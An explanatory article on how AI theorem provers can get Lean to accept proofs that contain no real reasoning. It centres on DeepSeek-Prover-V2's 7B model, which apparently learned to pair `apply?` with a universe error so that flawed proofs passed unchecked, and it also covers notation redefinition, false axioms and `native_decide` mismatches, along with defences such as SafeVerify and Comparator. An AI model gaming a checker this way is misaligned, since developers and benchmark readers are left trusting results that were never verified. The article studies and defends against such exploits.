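# How language-model provers can satisfy a proof checker without substantive reasoning

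## How a proof assistant's verdict becomes a reward

Language-model provers are AI systems that write mathematical proofs as computer code. A second program, the proof assistant, reads the code and accepts or rejects it. The most relevant proof assistants here are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025), and most work with language models uses Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a check has too many steps to do by hand, so software does it. People used to write formal proofs themselves, which was slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 language models took over much of this writing. In September Anthropic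 announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days to generate.

Nobody reads 13 million lines, so developers rely on the proof assistant's verdict instead. They also train their provers on that verdict and rank them by it. This makes sense if an accepted proof shows that the model reasoned its way to the theorem, and often it does. But the proof assistant checks something narrower, and a model can sometimes earn acceptance because the software missed an error, the theorem as coded was empty or too weak, or a search procedure inside the proof assistant found the proof. These gaps arise at different points between the text of a proof and the reward that a training program records.

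### A statement and its proof

Take the fact that x² + y² ≥ 2xy for all real numbers x and y. On paper the proof is short. A square is never negative, so (x − y)² ≥ 0. Multiplying out gives x² − 2xy + y² ≥ 0, and adding 2xy to both sides gives the result. In Lean, the theorem and a one-line proof look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_squares (x y : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y := by
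  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The formal statement is the part between the theorem's name and `:=`. It introduces two real numbers and asserts an inequality about them. Everything after `by` is the proof.

At each point in a proof, Lean keeps track of a goal, which is what remains to be proved, and a context, which holds the objects and assumptions available for proving it. Here the context starts with x and y, and the goal is the inequality. A tactic is a command that can rewrite the goal, split it into smaller goals or prove it outright. The proof is complete when no goal remains. In the example, a single tactic, `nlinarith`, completes the proof. It searches for a proof of an inequality, using the hint given in square brackets. The hint is the theorem `sq_nonneg`, which states that every square is at least zero, applied to x − y.

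That theorem comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean that the first line of the file loads. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A proof can cite any of these theorems and definitions, much as a mathematician cites a known result.

*Basics*, a chapter of an online Lean textbook, gives a longer version of the same proof, using the letters a and b. It first shows that a² − 2ab + b² is at least zero by rewriting the expression as (a − b)², and then derives the inequality in several explicit steps. The chapter says that finding the first fact is the only clever part, and that `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, can do the rest from there. In the one-line proof, the clever part is just the expression x − y inside the brackets.

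A statement can compile without a proof, and it need not be true. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. The code compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the claim fails when a, b and c are all 0. Because the claim is false, no proof of it will compile, which is some protection. That protection would be missing if the mistake had made the statement easier to prove but left it true.

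### From the text to the kernel

The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages a theorem's text passes through before the final check. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. The elaborator then translates the result into Lean's core language, in which every detail is explicit. Tactics run during this translation. When the tactic `nlinarith` succeeds, it produces a proof term, an expression in the core language that spells out each inference. These stages, together with the error messages, make up the front end.

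The last step is the kernel, a small program that checks whether the proof term obeys the rules of the core language and proves the statement. It does not check the tactic script. Lean can use elaborate tactics because, if a faulty one produces a bad proof term, the kernel should reject that term. The Lean Language Reference says that bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness, which means that the system accepts only what follows from its axioms.

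*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, limits the guarantee to proofs that a user exports from Lean and checks separately. Anyone who relies on an ordinary run of Lean also trusts the parser and the elaborator, which are large and flexible. A Lean file can define new notation that takes effect from the next command on, so the same line of text can mean different things in different files. Lean's front end also produces the messages that report the result of the check.

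Even a perfect kernel checks only whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Any file may declare a new axiom, and Lean cannot check whether it is true or consistent with the others. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* includes an example that declares a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5. The kernel accepts this proof because the conclusion does follow from the axiom.

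Three axioms are standard in Lean, and ordinary mathematics uses them freely:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, in the way that 1/2 and 2/4 are one fraction.
- `Classical.choice` produces an element of any type that has at least one. Classical reasoning in Lean, including the rule that every proposition is either true or false, rests on it.

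Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. If it replaces the `nlinarith` line, the file still compiles, with a warning. People use it to sketch a long proof first and fill in the steps later. Lean fills the gap with an additional axiom, `sorryAx`, which proves any statement. The warning is easy to miss when the `sorry` is in another theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows its marks of success beside a theorem even when an earlier theorem it depends on contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes this dependency by listing every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For the running example, it lists the three standard axioms. With `sorry` in the proof, the list would include `sorryAx`.

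### The verifier reward

To train a model on Lean's verdict, developers turn the verdict into a number. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, write the usual choice as

R(x, y) = 1 if y proves x, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is a formal statement and y is a candidate proof, not the real numbers in the running example. On that example, the script `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]` earns 1, while `ring`, a tactic for proving equations, earns 0 because it cannot prove an inequality. There is no partial credit, so a hundred-line proof with one bad step also earns 0.

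Expert iteration is the simplest way to use this number. The developer samples many proofs from the current model, keeps those that Lean accepts, trains the model further on them, and repeats the cycle. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) suggested such a loop for GPT-f, an early OpenAI prover, in which it would keep training on the proofs it generated.

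Reinforcement learning uses the failures too. In the version that He and colleagues used, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 9,600 statements, and Lean scored every attempt 1 or 0. The training algorithm compared the attempts at each statement and pushed the model towards those that scored 1 and away from those that scored 0. If all the attempts at a statement succeeded, or all failed, the algorithm had no difference in scores to learn from. Nobody had to write a reference proof. Neither method records why Lean accepted a proof, so a proof that passed because of a flaw in the software enters training as a 1, just like a proof with a real idea in it.

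### How benchmarks count success

The same verdict serves for scoring. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled proofs is accepted. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 1% chance of solving a problem at k = 1, about 63% at k = 100 and over 99% at k = 512. This is a fair way to measure a system that people will use by sampling many proofs and keeping one that works. But the same arithmetic applies to errors. If one attempt in a thousand gets a bad proof past the check, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false accept, which is enough to mark the problem as solved.

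*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021), one of two benchmarks that come up often in this field, contains 488 formal statements, split evenly into test and validation sets. Each set has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and 60 from two American competitions, the AMC and the AIME. The rest are mostly school-level exercises in algebra and number theory. The paper's best result on the test set came from a version of GPT-f working in Lean, which proved 24.6% of the statements at pass@1 and 29.2% at pass@8.

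A harder benchmark, *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024), contains formal statements of 640 problems from the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an undergraduate contest in the United States and Canada. With ten attempts per problem, GPT-4 proved one of them in Lean. The Lean part has since grown to 672 problems, and in August 2026 the company Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its system had solved them all.

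"Solved" describes a different kind of effort here than it did in 2021. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one problem. The checker now guides the search during an attempt, so k, which counts only attempts, no longer gives much idea of how often a system has called the checker. Scoring is still binary. On ProofBench, a newer benchmark tracked by the research group Epoch AI, a model can take up to 40 turns per problem, searching Mathlib and running code, but it gets credit only if Lean accepts the final proof.

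### Why developers like the signal

A proof assistant's verdict is an appealing reward because the assistant checks every step, costs little to run and gives the same answer each time. Older benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K instead compare a model's final number with the correct one. According to the *PutnamBench* website, a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and no program can reliably check reasoning in ordinary English. Human graders could check it, but not millions of times. Polu and Sutskever compared theorem proving with Go because in both, a program can determine success automatically and a system can generate new training data from its own attempts. They had in mind AlphaZero, which had mastered Go by playing against itself.

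The human work shifts to writing the formal statements. Zheng and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for each, and Tsoukalas and colleagues about 25, plus 10 more for a second person to verify it. That is manageable for a benchmark of a few hundred problems but too slow for large-scale training data, so developers turn to autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal code. Most of the statements that He and colleagues used for training came from Lean Workbook, a set of about 140,000 machine-translated statements. Separate systems then write the formal statement, prove it and check the proof.

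He and colleagues call Lean a "perfect verifier" and describe formal verification as "immune to spurious solutions". These descriptions are true of the formula by definition, since R(x, y) is 1 only when y proves x. But a training program checks whether a particular software pipeline reported success on a particular file, because it cannot evaluate the formula directly. Also, x is the formal statement, which may not be the problem that somebody wanted solved. An accepted proof is evidence of mathematical reasoning by the model only if four conditions hold.

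### Four conditions

**The check must have run properly.** Lean has to process the whole file, and any error has to reach the program that assigns the reward. Practical limits such as memory can prevent this. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the result until he could compile the code on a machine with 96 processor cores. In training, a script checks this many thousands of times without a person watching. If the script treats the absence of an error message as success, a proof that failed the check gets the same reward as a correct one whenever its error message is lost.

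**The checker must be sound.** Even if the check runs to completion, the kernel must have no bugs that let a false theorem through, and the proof must not rely on an axiom that someone has quietly added. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. This classification makes sense whatever the model's intentions, because training on the verdict favours any proof that passes and so amounts to a search for weak spots, much like an attacker's.

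**The statement must mean what was intended.** Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but, as the manual states, not that the statement is the intended one. If the running example used ℕ instead of ℝ, a correct proof would cover only whole numbers. Such faults are common even in handwritten benchmarks. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems in miniF2F. Aleph achieved its perfect score on PutnamBench only after 28 faulty statements were corrected. Aleph itself had flagged the faults, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections.

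**The model must have supplied the reasoning.** This condition is the hardest to pin down, because a Lean proof is always a joint product of the script and the tactics. Zheng and colleagues give an example similar to the one above. GPT-f had to show that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2, and it did so with a single call to `nlinarith` and three hints, one of which was that (a − b)² is at least zero. A simple search program that tried tactics in turn, without a language model, failed on the same problem because `nlinarith` could not find the proof without hints. GPT-f therefore contributed the hints, which were arguably the one thing that mattered. A proof earns the same reward of 1 on problems where the model has nothing left to contribute. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that an SMT solver, a general-purpose program for logic and arithmetic, can immediately solve many of the problems in miniF2F.

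## Errors the checking software failed to report: DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The best-documented failure of the first condition, that the check must have run properly, dates from 2025. On 30 April the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover for Lean, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems and 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, where the earlier provers in DeepSeek's comparison had proved at most eight. Jiang (2025) announced the record the same day in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion on Zulip, the chat site for Lean's users and developers. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, replied that it was a huge improvement. Within two days, participants had established that three of DeepSeek's published proofs proved nothing and that Lean's kernel had never checked them.

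### A result that went the wrong way

DeepSeek ran each model in two modes. With chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary language before it writes the Lean code. Without it, the model writes the code straight away. These are the numbers of PutnamBench problems that DeepSeek first reported as solved:

| Model and mode | 32 samples | 128 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671B, with chain of thought | 22 | 33 | 49 |
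| 671B, without | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| 7B, with chain of thought | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 7B, without | 11 | 15 | 23 |

Reasoning before writing a proof tripled the 671B model's score at 1,024 samples, as one would expect, but it halved the 7B model's score. When neither model used chain of thought, the 7B model outscored the 671B model, which is almost a hundred times its size.

Whatever helped the 7B model on PutnamBench helped most when the model skipped chain of thought, and DeepSeek's other benchmarks showed no similar effect. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises, the 7B model scored 29.6% with chain of thought and 24.7% without, and the 671B model scored higher in both modes. The 7B model also did better with chain of thought on miniF2F.

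DeepSeek noticed the anomaly but took it for a new skill. In its paper, under the heading of skill discovery, DeepSeek reported that the 7B model had solved 13 problems that the 671B model had not, which would raise the combined total to 62. The smaller model's proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and a related theorem, and the larger model's did not. `Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal, which measures the size of a finite or infinite set, into a natural number. DeepSeek suggested that this technique helped with problems about the sizes of finite sets, and printed two examples in an appendix.

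One of the two was a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition. It concerns an n × n grid filled with 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly as many places as they differ. The task is to prove that if some a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab ≤ n. This is true because of the condition on the rows, so a proof has to use that condition. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reprints the model's proof, which never uses it. The proof converts ab and n to cardinals and back, which changes neither number, and leaves a tactic called `apply?` to prove that ab ≤ n, which is the entire theorem.

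### How Lean's users found it

On 1 May Wang Jingting, who had been trying out the 7B model, wrote in Jiang's thread that both proofs in the appendix contained `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute, a researcher on AI theorem proving, added that one of the proofs ignored most of the problem's assumptions. Marco Dos Santos ran the first proof through the Kimina Lean Server, a separate program for checking proofs in bulk, which classed it as valid only if `sorry` is allowed.

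Auguste Poiroux then checked every miniF2F proof that DeepSeek had released, using his own tool, LeanInteract, with Lean 4.9.0, the July 2024 version that DeepSeek had used. The check found no problems, and he guessed that DeepSeek had merely made a mistake in its appendix. Five minutes later, Pietro Monticone pointed out a miniF2F proof that contained `apply?`. Poiroux's check had missed it for the same reason as DeepSeek's. Both relied on a warning about `sorry`, which Lean 4.9.0 did not give for this proof.

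Thomas Zhu ran the released proofs in a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project the next day and found that the warning was missing from Lean's own output. The day before, people in the thread had wrongly suspected other causes. One theory blamed the REPL (read-eval-print loop), the program that passes code to Lean and returns Lean's messages. Zhu's own theory, which his test ruled out, was that the warning had been lost among other messages, because `apply?` can print hundreds of lines of suggestions and the code editor VS Code stops displaying messages after 500.

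### How the fault worked

People use `apply?` while writing a proof to search the library for theorems that might fit the current goal. It prints suggestions, and the user is meant to paste one in. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` prints the partial matches and fills the goal with a `sorry`. Eric Wieser explained in the thread Jiang started that Lean would otherwise keep reporting an unsolved goal that users were already working on. A finished proof should therefore never contain `apply?`, and Lean usually warns about the `sorry` it leaves. Even version 4.9.0 gives this warning when a file uses `apply?` on an obviously false statement.

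The model's proofs had a second ingredient. Lean arranges types in levels, called universes, because a type of all types would lead to a paradox. Every cardinal belongs to some universe. If a proof brings in a cardinal without fixing its universe, Lean ends up with a level that appears nowhere in the theorem's statement, and that is an error. With the names changed, a short example from the thread looks like this:

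```
theorem any_le_any (a b : ℕ) : a ≤ b := by
  calc
    a ≤ Cardinal.toNat b := by apply?
    _ = b := by simp
```

The statement is false, since a could be 1 and b could be 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues and the Zulip users between them worked out what Lean 4.9.0 does with such a file:

1. `apply?` finds nothing that closes the goal and fills it with a "synthetic" `sorry`. Lean keeps this kind of placeholder for places where it has already shown the user an error, but `apply?` has shown none.
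2. The elaborator finishes the proof and runs into the universe error. Because of the synthetic `sorry`, Lean treats the new error as a mere consequence of an earlier one and does not print it.
3. The error stops the process before Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of definitions and theorems that later code can use. The kernel never receives the proof.
4. Lean gives its warning about `sorry` only when it adds a theorem, so that warning does not appear either.

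The user sees some suggestions but no warning or error. This happens only when `apply?` is combined with the universe error. With `apply?` alone, Lean adds the theorem and prints the warning. If an ordinary `sorry` replaces `apply?`, Lean prints the universe error.

DeepSeek's checker relied only on that output. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said in Jiang's thread that version 1.5 had judged proofs by Lean's warning messages and that V2 should have used the same mechanism. Under such a rule, a proof scores 1 if the messages include no error and no warning about `sorry`. But the absence of these messages can mean either that the proof is correct or that Lean stopped before it had anything to report. Leni Aniva, who works on a tool for connecting AI systems to Lean, observed that Lean has no single message for an incorrect proof, so engineers who rely on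 messages have to cover every way a proof can fail. A better rule would also require positive evidence, such as the presence of the theorem in the environment.

### How far the damage went

DeepSeek had released proofs of 439 miniF2F problems, 217 from the test set and 222 from the validation set. A member of the Zulip discussion searched their text and found `apply?` in only one. Volunteers then spent several days rechecking all 439 by stricter methods, and only that proof failed. Another had looked suspicious, but it passed on a larger machine because it needed about 18 gigabytes of memory.

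The faulty proof was of the claim that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. This follows quickly from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but the model wrote `apply?` instead of proving that inequality. The universe error came from `Type*`, a notation for a type in an unspecified universe, and not from a cardinal. The problem belongs to the validation set, so the headline figure of 88.9% on the test set was unaffected.

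Lean's build command reported success despite the fault, and the editor showed no error. Rute (2025) noted in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that even lean4checker, which runs a file's compiled theorems through the kernel a second time, would not have caught the fault alone, because the bad theorem was not among them. Running `#print axioms` on the theorem's name did expose the fault, by reporting that no such theorem existed. SafeVerify, which compares a compiled proof with the statement it is supposed to prove, and a program that Rob Lewis had written for marking students' homework also detected that the theorem was missing.

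A newer version of Lean would have helped too. Users in Jiang's thread found the silent behaviour only in versions up to 4.12.0, and DeepSeek was probably still on 4.9.0 because it had built its tools and data around that version. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the underlying bug was fixed in version 4.20.0. *LeanTree* (2025), a system for searching for proofs in Lean, takes the blunter precaution of banning `apply?` unless the user asks for it.

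### Whose bug was it, and did the model learn it?

Rute first described the episode in the thread as an AI agent finding a soundness bug in Lean. Patrick Massot objected that a soundness bug must be in the kernel, which had not accepted anything false. He mainly blamed an AI pipeline that did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proof. Rute dropped the term, but replied that 99% of Lean users never check their proofs externally either, and that a student could use the same trick to cheat on an assignment. Each was right about part of the problem. Lean's front end had a bug, because it detected an error and failed to print it. DeepSeek had then built a reward on the assumption that Lean always prints its errors, a mistake that a one-line command would have exposed.

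It was harder to tell whether the model had learned the trick or stumbled on it. Zhu argued at first that it was a coincidence. Part of the confusion came from a different bug, which he had found by accident while investigating in Lean 4.19.0. In that version, a theorem with a stray universe produces a visible error, but `#print axioms` wrongly lists it as depending on no axioms. Rute had mistaken this for the bug that the model exploited. Zhu pointed out that DeepSeek, as far as he knew, did not use `#print axioms`, and that its Lean version was much older.

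Rute also raised a difficulty for his own view. If `apply?` could get any goal accepted, the model should have used it everywhere, but it did not. Aniva suggested that DeepSeek had not trained it for long enough. A better explanation, which nobody in the thread had yet worked out, is that `apply?` works only in combination with a universe error, and the rest of the file must still compile. A model that tried `apply?` by itself would get the warning and a score of 0.

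On 2 May, after reproducing the bug in version 4.9.0, Zhu retracted much of what he had said. He changed his mind because the 7B model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", and this was exactly the sort of thing needed to trigger the bug. He thought DeepSeek's passage on skill discovery needed rewriting, though he conceded that learning to exploit a bug in the proving environment was a kind of skill.

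His second view is more convincing. The detour through cardinals has no mathematical purpose, but it affects the checker considerably. The model could have learned the combination without understanding that effect. If it produced the combination once by chance, on a problem where genuine attempts were failing, the falsely accepted proof would have been the only one for training to reinforce. Xin had never seen `apply?` in the proofs of version 1.5, so the pattern seems to have arisen during the development of V2. Only DeepSeek has the training records that could show when.

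### What DeepSeek corrected

In Jiang's thread, only Xin answered for DeepSeek. He had done early work on V2, but his colleagues continued the project after he left, and he warned that the company rarely discusses its work with the public. DeepSeek did send its PutnamBench proofs to Tsoukalas. In May, InfoQ (2025) had quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, on the suspicion that these proofs were "nonsense".

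The suspicion was wrong for the 49 proofs behind the headline result. Tsoukalas reported on 3 June that all 49 had passed SafeVerify. However, he found slight errors in two of the formal statements, which had made those problems much easier than the originals. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, its score became 47 out of 657, still a record by a wide margin. Later papers, including *Hilbert* (2025) and *Goedel-Prover-V2*, report 47. The score dropped because those two problems failed the third condition, that the statement must mean what was intended, and not because of the `apply?` bug.

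DeepSeek addressed the bug in a revision of its paper a few weeks before August 2025. According to posts in the same thread, DeepSeek admitted in the new version that the 7B model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. What it had previously described as a skill, it now described as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. DeepSeek maintained that the behaviour was "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's output.

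GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, was unsure about that last claim. The bad miniF2F proof had disappeared from DeepSeek's released files, and in a table of the 671B model's results, the entry for one group of algebra problems in the validation set had dropped from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. This suggests that the 671B model had written the bad proof. But DeepSeek had collected its validation results over the course of training, when a 7B prover was also supplying proofs of subgoals, so the offending step could have come from the 7B prover.

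### The same model a year later

The 7B model remained available for download and still showed the same behavior. In August 2026, Vamshi and Yang's *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* tested it on 659 PutnamBench problems, using both plain sampling and a tree search. In the tree search, the model proposes intermediate steps, writes full proofs based on them, and spends more of its attempts on branches with high scores, which depend partly on whether Lean accepts the proofs. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that had compiled and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

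| Method and attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling, 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search, 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search, 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts added five problems to the solved count, one with a real solution and four with false accepts. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is accepted, so more attempts also create more chances for a false accept. The model had nearly run out of Putnam problems it could solve at this budget, but it could still get bad proofs past the checker on additional problems.

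Tree search might increase the number of false accepts, because a branch containing one looks promising. It did produce more of them than sampling, but at 128 attempts they made up a similar share of all accepted proofs, 44% for sampling and 43% for the search. Vamshi and Yang sensibly do not blame the search procedure, and their PutnamBench figures come from a single run.

The same analysis of two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover, found no accepted proof that depended on `sorryAx`. The set-up would have accepted such proofs from any model, but only DeepSeek's produced them, so the behavior seems to be a result of how DeepSeek trained the model rather than an accident. This also counts against the strong form of a claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that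 increases reward. Some provers do, but a model is unlikely to learn a trick that it never produces in training or that the training checker does not reward.

The checker accepted no such proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on two benchmarks of physics problems. On one of these benchmarks, which has 200 problems, the pattern that marks these proofs appeared on only one problem, and the code did not compile.

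Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which according to the Zulip users does report the `sorry`. On that version, `#print axioms` listed `sorryAx` and gave no error about a missing theorem, so Lean must have added the theorem to its environment. The bad proofs probably got through again because of the other part of Vamshi and Yang's first check, which they describe as a scan of the source text for the word `sorry`. A proof that uses `apply?` does not contain that word, even though the tactic inserts the placeholder. If this is right, the old Lean bug was no longer involved.

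### Clean messages from a working Lean

Lean's messages can also mislead when they omit no errors. DeepSeek's model writes a whole block of code, which could include changes to the notation used in the theorem. David Xu demonstrated this in the Zulip thread by redefining the square root notation to return its input unchanged, then proving that √2 = 2. Lean reported no error because the proof was correct under the new notation. SafeVerify rejected the file because it compares the compiled statement with a reference copy. Xu wrote this example himself, and nobody in the thread reported a model that had done the same.

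Rute mentioned an older case that did involve a prover. His team found that Graph2Tac, an AI system he had worked on for proving theorems in Coq, had been able to use an axiom equivalent to "false", which they had not checked for. As with the false axiom that proved 2 = 5, but unlike in DeepSeek's case, the kernel accepts such a proof. A checker that relies on error messages therefore misses the problem, which is visible only in the list of axioms.

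## Rechecking proofs, and faults in the checker itself

DeepSeek's checker relied on Lean's messages, so it passed proofs that had never reached the kernel. Stronger checks examine what Lean compiled. They also have to account for metaprograms, which a Lean file can contain because it is itself a program. Metaprograms run while Lean processes the file and can add notation, create tactics or change how Lean reads the text that follows. Mathematicians use them all the time, but a prover can also use them in many ways to fake a proof.

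In an October 2025 discussion between Rute and Böving (2025), Rute listed the exploits he knew of. A file can change what the notation in a theorem means, switch off the kernel's check, add fake theorems or abuse compiled computation. It can also crash Lean so that a theorem is never recorded, much as DeepSeek's proofs did, or exploit a bug in the command that lists axioms. The weaker checks stop only some of these exploits.

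### What each check catches

The quickest check, `#print axioms`, exposes a `sorry` or an added axiom, but it does not recheck Lean's record of proved theorems. If a metaprogram has added a theorem to that record without sending it to the kernel, the list of axioms can look normal.

Replaying the proof in the kernel with lean4checker closes this gap. The tool reads the binary files in which Lean stores compiled theorems and proofs, and it rejects a planted theorem that lacks a valid proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, the tool still assumes that the binary files are well formed, and an attacker could craft ones that are not. Building the project is also risky, because the author's metaprograms run during the build and can do anything to the computer. And lean4checker cannot check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted, so a valid proof of an easier statement passes.

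SafeVerify adds the missing comparison with a reference copy of the statement. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page recommends it over direct use of the compiler because it guards against metaprograms that manipulate Lean's record, extra axioms and buggy tactics. One project that uses it pays bounties for theorems, so people have a financial reason to cheat. Two weaknesses came up in a conversation among Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025). SafeVerify does not check the files that a proof imports, so it cannot verify a proof spread over several files. It can also reject correct proofs, because the same text can compile to slightly different things in different files. In training, those proofs would go unrewarded.

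SafeVerify was one volunteer's project. After the DeepSeek episode, Rute (2025) proposed that Lean adopt an officially supported tool of this kind, and by November 2025 the Lean developers had a working version, called Comparator. It works as follows:

1. The user writes the statement, without a proof, in a trusted file called the challenge.
2. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where malicious code should do no harm.
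3. It exports the compiled proof as plain data, which cannot run anything.
4. Outside the sandbox, it compares the exported statement with the challenge, checks the axioms, and replays the proof in Lean's kernel, in an outside kernel, or in both.

A challenge can also ask for an object and a theorem about it. In an example from Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the solution defines a number as 38 and proves that it is greater than 37. Comparator accepts this because it requires the number to have a particular name and type, but not a particular value.

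The Lean Language Reference calls this procedure the "gold standard" and now recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user still has to trust the sandbox, Comparator's own code, the soundness of Lean's logic and the theorem statement in the challenge. The kernels must also have no fault in common.

Outside kernels exist to make it less likely that checkers share a fault. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, made such kernels much easier to use. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the new command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. Adding `--paranoid` also runs four more kernels and a build of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted.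 As de Moura describes it, the command does not compare the statements being proved with a trusted copy, a check that Comparator still performs.

All of this takes time, and a training run may need to score millions of proofs. Rute wanted a checker fast enough for training, perhaps one that would not recheck all of Mathlib for every attempt.

### Computation that the kernel does not repeat

Some proofs contain a calculation that is too long for the kernel. Suppose a proof needs the fact that 104,729 is prime. The tactic `decide` can run a primality test by working through the definitions, and the kernel checks the result, but this is slow. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the test into machine code, runs it and records the answer as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation.

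Anyone who relies on a `native_decide` proof trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, along with any fast code that programmers have substituted for mathematical definitions in the libraries. If the fast code and the definition disagree, `native_decide` can prove one answer and ordinary reasoning can prove the other, and any theorem follows from that contradiction. Outside kernels can't check these proofs because they can't run Lean's compiler.

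Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a disagreement of this kind, which the security company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text string. When asked for a part at an extremely distant position, the function's definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole string. This mismatch allowed a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed its usual marks of success. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

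The kernel was not at fault, and `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing an extra axiom. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each compiled calculation, so a reader can see which answers the proof takes from the compiler. Older versions showed one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`.

Banning `native_decide` would be safe but would also reject legitimate proofs. By December 2025, several AI systems, including Kimina Prover and Claude Opus 4.5, were known to use it, mostly for harmless calculations. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, GasStationManager (2025) suggested accepting a use of `native_decide` once someone has proved the same goal without it, and having AI systems search for those proofs.

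### An audit of released proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) measured how often published proofs depend on the compiler. The 2026 audit covered every proof the developers of three provers had released, using four checks: an inspection of the axioms, a search for banned tactics, a probe for counterexamples and a score for how well each formal statement matches the original problem.

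Yang and colleagues inspected the axioms used in 635 proofs of miniF2F problems, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. They compiled each set with the version of Mathlib that its prover had used. All 635 passed a check that allows the three standard axioms and those that express trust in the compiler. Under a stricter check that allows only the standard three, all of DeepSeek's proofs passed, but 11 of Kimina's (about 6%) failed. Those 11 were exactly the ones that used `native_decide`.

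This result is reassuring about these proofs, but it does not show that DeepSeek's model produces only valid ones. The total of 438 is one fewer than in the original release, probably because the bad proof was no longer in the files. Developers also choose which proofs to publish. When Vamshi and Yang sampled new proofs for PutnamBench from the 7B version of the same model, it produced many false accepts.

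The third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, could not be audited because the files released as its miniF2F proofs contain only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` where the proofs should be. Its score may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it from these files.

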